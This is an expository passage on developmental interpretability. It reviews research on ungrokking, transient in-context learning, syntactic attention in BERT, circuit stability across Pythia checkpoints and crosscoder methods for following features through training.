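A network that has learned a general circuit for modular addition can go back to memorising answers, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113 until test accuracy reached 100%, then continued training on a subset of the same examples. The networks kept generalising if the subset was large enough, but otherwise their accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. The change was sharp and occurred at somewhat fewer than 1,500 of the 12,769 possible pairs.

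The networks saw no new examples, so new material can't have overwritten the general circuit. The team explains the switch by circuit efficiency, meaning that memorising a small enough set of answers requires smaller weights than the general method does. On this account, the strength of weight decay should affect how fast a network switches but not where it ends up, because it penalises both solutions by the same rule. In the experiments, final accuracy was almost identical across different strengths of weight decay. The team also saw ungrokking on other tasks.

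The network went back to memorising, but it may have stored the small subset afresh rather than recovered its earlier memorised answers. The fall in test accuracy also doesn't rule out that weak traces of the general circuit survived.

Modular addition is an unusually good task for testing whether a lost circuit leaves a trace. The general circuit relies on a few key frequencies, which vary between networks. Researchers could retrain an ungrokked network on the full dataset and check whether it settles on the same frequencies as before. Addition modulo 113 has 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million possible sets of five. If all sets were equally likely, a network would hardly ever return to the same five by chance, so a match would be much stronger evidence of a surviving trace than fast relearning would be.

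### Circuits that faded in ordinary training

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions in which ICL faded from the Omniglot networks. The data for those networks never changed, and ICL would still have answered every training sequence correctly. Ungrokking has the most similar outcome, because memorized answers replace a general solution, but it begins only when researchers shrink the dataset.

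The slow erasure that Luo and colleagues found may also not generalize to other networks. Their reduced grammar contained nothing new to learn, so the representations of deleted rules could remain, unused, until noise gradually erased them. In the two-layer Omniglot network, training gave the first-layer heads a new role. If a steady gradient drove that change, it could have destroyed the old role much sooner than noise would. Changing the learning rate would be a simple way to test this, since Singh and colleagues also used Adam. Halving it should roughly double the time ICL takes to fade if a steady gradient is the cause, and quadruple it if noise is.

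There is some evidence that abilities lost in ordinary training leave traces. Bernstein and colleagues recovered part of the general regression method without retraining. Anand and colleagues found that GPT-2 large could handle syllogisms with unseen tokens after brief fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence because they had no comparison model that had never had the ability, so the fine-tuning may have taught it from scratch.

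Whether ICL returns also depends on the data, since ICL never appeared on ordinary training sequences once CIWL was well developed. Parts of a circuit could be available even when using them would barely reduce the training loss.

A direct test would take the two-layer network after ICL has disappeared and continue training it on sequences with randomly assigned labels, which only ICL can solve. A suitable control would be the network in which Singh and colleagues blocked attention to the previous position, because it developed CIWL but never ICL. Researchers could remove the block and train it on the same data.

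Suppose ICL takes 50 million sequences to form in a random network, 10 million in the previously blocked network, and 6 million in the network that once had it. Savings would be 0.88 against the random network and 0.4 against the blocked one. The lower figure is the better estimate of the lasting effect of the earlier period of ICL, because the blocked network also benefits from CIWL.

Researchers could locate the trace by resetting the first layer to random weights before retraining. If the advantage over the blocked network disappeared, the first layer had probably kept something of its old role; otherwise, the trace would be elsewhere, most likely in the second layer. They could also check whether the same previous-token heads returned, and repeat the test from later checkpoints to see how long any trace lasts.

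The same experiment would be much harder in a language model. Researchers could fine-tune the final Pythia model on repeated random tokens and check whether the heads that had stopped doing induction started again. But the control would have to be a language model that had never formed induction heads, and in the one attempt described in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the model relearned them after each reset.

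## What an analysis of the finished network misses

Someone with only the final weights of the two-layer Omniglot network could work out what both layers do, but not why the network uses two when one is enough for context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It probably uses two because it needed both for in-context learning (ICL) earlier in training, and only checkpoints from that period show this.

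### The argument from history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, uses the term "interpretability creationism" for methods that look only at a network's final state and ignore how training produced it. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, argues against such methods and gives an example from biology. Europeans once believed that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. That explanation fits the bird's behaviour, and it took the theory of evolution to show that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird.

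Explanations of language models can go wrong in the same way. In some models, words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar internal representations. The model may be grouping words into phrases, or the words may just occur together often, as "football" and "match" do. Saphra considers grouping the more likely explanation for some models because of the order in which they learn. Local patterns come first, and models learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

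Saphra's own team faced a similar problem when they fine-tuned text classifiers many times with different random seeds. The resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently, and the team suspected that each run was trapped in one region of the loss surface. But the worse cluster might only have contained slower runs that hadn't yet reached the better one. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster settled further into it with more training, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

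In the later paper *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, argue that most research on circuits describes what a model computes without explaining why the computation developed. A description of one network may not hold for a run with another random seed, whereas an explanation of why the computation developed would apply to any model that the same training process produces. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and design training to produce chosen properties. They don't consider prediction alone enough, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything. Barez and colleagues call research that seeks such explanations developmental interpretability, and distinguish it from work that follows models over time to forecast or control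 them.

### Leftover, formative and hidden structure

A finished network may contain structure left over from an earlier strategy, which Saphra compares to the human tailbone. For example, some neurons in classifiers respond mainly to one output class, and they once looked like a promising way to interpret networks. As Biderman and colleagues recount, Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later showed that they are a remnant of early training. Ablating the neurons in the finished network could show that it doesn't need them, but wouldn't explain why they are there.

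An early structure may also have shaped its successor and then vanished. The final weights may then contain no trace of it, and researchers have to change the early part of training to show that it influenced what came later.

A weaker strategy may remain in the finished network alongside a dominant one, as when fine-tuned networks still represented grammar rules that they had stopped using. A thorough analysis of the final weights could in principle find the weaker strategy, but researchers would need to know what to look for. They can learn this from an earlier checkpoint, in which that strategy was still dominant.

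Ablation can also make a leftover part of a finished network look essential. Ablating the part puts the network into an unusual internal state, which may disrupt it even if it would have learned the task equally well without that part. Researchers have to intervene during training to find out whether a network needed a structure in order to learn.

### Changing the history of a masked language model

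*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When BERT fills in "nests" after "builds ugly", for example, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". In 25 finished BERT models trained from different random seeds, the amount of this syntactic attention was unrelated to how well the models handled grammar or predicted missing words. Comparing the finished models therefore gave no reason to think that this attention mattered.

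The timing of syntactic attention suggested otherwise. It appeared abruptly, just as the loss began a steep drop that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models' grammar also improved abruptly, as measured by BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right when it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

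To test whether the grammar depended on syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in missing words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$. The score $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight any head places on such a pair, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The team trained 12-layer models from three random seeds in each setting. In one setting, they suppressed syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps, then set $\lambda$ to zero.

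| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar score, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar score, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training made the models worse at both grammar and word prediction. Encouraging it throughout didn't clearly improve grammar and greatly raised the loss. But in both settings the extra loss term was still active at the end of training, so the results may reflect the models' attention at that point more than the effects of their earlier training. The models that returned to the ordinary loss are a better test of those earlier effects.

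After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. The loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps, but not at 300,000. Longer suppression did more harm. After about 6,000 steps without syntactic attention, the models developed another strategy, which seems to rely on more distant words. If suppression ended once this strategy was established, syntactic attention no longer rose abruptly. The models did worst if suppression ended while the strategy was still forming. This comparison is from 100,000 steps, so some of the models might have caught up later.

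This is good evidence that an early strategy can affect which strategy a network acquires next. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker, because the briefly suppressed models ended with the same loss as the ordinary ones. Despite the equal loss, their predictions still differed more from those of ordinary models than the predictions of two ordinary models with different seeds differed from each other.

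Syntactic attention persists in ordinary BERT training, but researchers can run the same kind of experiment on transient circuits by blocking them during training. When Singh and colleagues blocked in-context learning (ICL) in the two-layer Omniglot network, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) still developed. CIWL therefore didn't need ICL, though ICL may explain how the finished network is wired.

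### The case for the final weights

A finished network's output depends only on its input and its weights, so a complete analysis of the weights would be enough to predict what the network will do. Even the effect of further training depends only on the current weights, the state of the optimiser and the new data. Saphra accepts that some claims need no training history, such as that a neuron responds to a particular property. Explaining why a structure exists does require that history. The history is also useful in practice, because nobody has a complete analysis of a large network and earlier checkpoints can suggest what to look for.

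Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provide evidence that a final checkpoint can be fairly representative of earlier ones. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four simple tasks:

- picking the right name in sentences like the one about Mark and Rebecca;
- picking a pronoun that fits a name;
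- completing a range of years with a later year;
- making a verb agree with its subject.

At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

The models rarely lost these abilities, but individual heads lost their functions. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence, which helps with the years task, also lost its function, and another head took over at the same time.

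Tigges and colleagues studied the name task more closely to see whether the method changed along with the heads. The final circuit follows much the same steps as the one in GPT-2 small, with a last group of heads that raises the score of the right name or lowers that of the wrong one. The team then went back to earlier checkpoints and measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group, and they didn't change dramatically when individual heads changed.

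An analysis of the final network would therefore have identified the right method for most of training but some of the wrong heads for earlier checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues accept this result (Biderman worked on both papers) and conclude that claims about single neurons are often too specific to count as stable findings.

But the test begins only once every type of head is present, so it can't detect an earlier strategy. It also checks earlier checkpoints for the final method, and the measured shares don't rule out a contribution from a second method. Tigges and colleagues tested the method's stability on only one of the four tasks, and they caution that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

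### Following features across checkpoints

Attention heads are easy to follow through training because each has a fixed place in the network. Many features are instead directions in the network's activations, and these directions can rotate during training. A sparse autoencoder finds such features by approximating each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. However, autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce dictionaries whose entries don't correspond.

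A crosscoder learns one set of features for several checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, define it as

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta},$$

where $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation vector of checkpoint $\theta$ on input $x$. All the checkpoints share the list $f(x)$, which gives the strength of each feature on that input. The function $\sigma$ keeps most entries at zero, and each checkpoint has its own decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^\theta$, which turns the list back into an approximation of that checkpoint's activations.

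Training penalises active features in proportion to the length of their decoder vectors, so if a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a particular checkpoint, its vector there shrinks almost to zero. Lengths of 0.1, 1 and 0.1 at three successive checkpoints would indicate a feature that rose and then fell.

Ge and colleagues applied this method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features were already present in the random initial weights and gradually faded during training. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and lasted. In Pythia 160M, most of these later features were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so these features must have lasted for nearly all the rest of training. The features that most clearly faded therefore came from the random initial weights rather than from a strategy the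 network had learned.

A feature can persist while its effect on a task changes. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb form, and then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. These are four of the features they found in Pythia 1B:

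| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| the word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues found that detectors for particular word pieces tended to fade, while more general grammatical features became more important. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off. The shares don't show how large each effect was, and the effects were estimated from gradients instead of by removing every feature in turn.

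*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns against treating crosscoder features as ground truth. Ge and colleagues occasionally found similar features split between two entries. If each entry covered a different part of training, one feature would seem to disappear and another to replace it, even though the network had kept the same concept. A fading feature also doesn't show which heads or MLPs have changed.

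In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for early features that shaped later ones. They trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M, and matched features that were active on the same text. In each model, they found about 50 features that stayed stable through most of training, more than half of them present by step 1,000. By the end of training, 64% of active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger had contexts that fell largely within those of the stable features, either directly or through a chain of other features.

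Removing the stable features from the larger model raised the loss by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14 for a similar number of comparable features that hadn't lasted. In the smaller model, the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error. An analyst with only the final checkpoint couldn't make this comparison, because it doesn't show which features have lasted.

It is unclear whether the early features shaped the later ones. Stecher and colleagues screened out links that chance could explain, but a feature that is active in many contexts can overlap with narrower ones without having influenced them. A stronger test would be to suppress some of the early features during training, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention, and see whether the later ones still form.

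### What happens between checkpoints

All these comparisons depend on which checkpoints were saved. Suppose a structure lasts $d$ steps, checkpoints are $s$ steps apart, and the structure is equally likely to start at any point between two checkpoints. If $d$ is smaller than $s$, the chance that any checkpoint contains the structure is $d/s$. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a structure that lasts 300 steps has a 30% chance of appearing in one. Even then it would appear only once, which makes it hard to distinguish from a random fluctuation.

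Pythia's public checkpoints come from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then from every thousandth step. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a window that would contain only one Pythia checkpoint. There are also no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, just before most of the lasting features that Ge and colleagues tracked became visible.

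Widely spaced checkpoints can also obscure the order of events. In ordinary BERT training, the ability to use short and long stretches of context seemed to improve all at once, but Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out a rapid sequence of separate improvements between two checkpoints.

Researchers usually analyse only some of the available checkpoints, partly because the compute needed to train a crosscoder grows in proportion to their number. The first two checkpoints that Stecher and colleagues used were steps 0 and 1,000, so they would have missed any feature that formed and vanished in between. They estimate that features changed about 40 times faster in that period than afterwards. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations, and acknowledge that this choice can affect their conclusions. Without the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, they would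 have missed the brief importance of the feature for multi-word nouns, and the feature for "man" would have seemed important throughout.

The overall loss is a poor guide to when extra checkpoints are needed. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found that performance on particular groups of examples often improves suddenly during training, but the smooth overall loss curve hides these improvements. Their method separates changes in the loss along different directions in weight space, then groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways. Researchers could use it to find periods of training to study more closely.

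Researchers who have a network's checkpoints, its training data in the original order and the saved state of the optimiser can resume training from the checkpoint before a gap and save the weights more often. To study the start of OLMoE's training, which no public checkpoint covers, they would have to begin again from the initial weights.
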